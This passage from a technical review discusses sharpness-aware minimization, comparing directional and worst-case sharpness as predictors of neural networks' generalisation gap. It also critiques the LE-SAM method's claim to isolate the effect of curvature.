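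| Measure | Spearman correlation with the gap | Kendall correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Directional sharpness, five steps, batches of 16 | 0.902 | 0.702 |
| Worst-case sharpness on the full training set | 0.601 | 0.577 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.702 means that the measure orders 85% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 79% for worst-case sharpness. Part of this correlation may reflect the difference between datasets, because Tan and colleagues pooled networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the generalisation gap is usually much larger on CIFAR-100. But the correlation was still 0.694 in a version of the Kendall coefficient that compares networks differing in one setting at a time.

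In a separate comparison of two networks, the SAM-trained network had a smaller generalisation gap than the SGD-trained one (0.205 against 0.273) but slightly higher static sharpness (0.195 against 0.170). Directional sharpness, like the gap, was lower for the SAM-trained network (1.1 against 5.7).

Directional sharpness gives a network with high, steady sharpness the same score as one with low, steady sharpness, so it is not a worst-case term either. It also depends on more than the population loss. Tan and colleagues trained one network on clean labels and another with 10% of the labels wrong, stopping both at 90% training accuracy. The two networks had the same test accuracy, but the directional sharpness of the clean one was 18% of the other's. Tan and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage for detecting faulty training, but a PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate concerns only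 accuracy, which was the same for both networks.

Wang and colleagues object that SAM mainly penalises the length of the gradient rather than curvature. At a radius of 0.05, a gradient of length 1 adds 0.05 to the loss, and a curvature of 24 in the gradient's direction adds 0.03. When the gradient's length shrinks to 0.1, its contribution falls to 0.005 and curvature dominates. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the first-order rise in the loss at a budget s by setting the radius to s/‖g‖ at each step, up to a cap. It beat SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 points for three networks on CIFAR-100, and by 0.7 and 0.8 points for two on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained with LE-SAM on CIFAR-100 also had a lower Hessian trace and a lower largest eigenvalue than one trained with SAM.

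The explanation given for LE-SAM is that a constant budget has no gradient, so only curvature can influence training. But the update also penalises the length of the gradient. Like SAM, LE-SAM uses the gradient at the perturbed weights, which is approximately g + Hε. With ε = s·g/‖g‖², this equals the gradient of L_S + s·log‖g‖. The logarithmic penalty has a stronger effect than SAM's when the gradient is small. The results are good evidence that a radius that adapts during training works better than a fixed one, but they do not separate the effect of curvature from that of gradient length.

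The timing of SAM's benefit fits an explanation through flatness. According to Tan and colleagues, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that using SAM for only the last one to five epochs generalises about as well as using it throughout training. Wang and colleagues likewise found only a small difference in accuracy between using SAM for a whole run and switching to it at epoch 160. These results would be expected if SAM worked by choosing a flatter end point, because a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the final weights and not on the path to them. But SAM lowers both the average and the worst-case rise in the loss, and these experiments cannot show which of the two matters.
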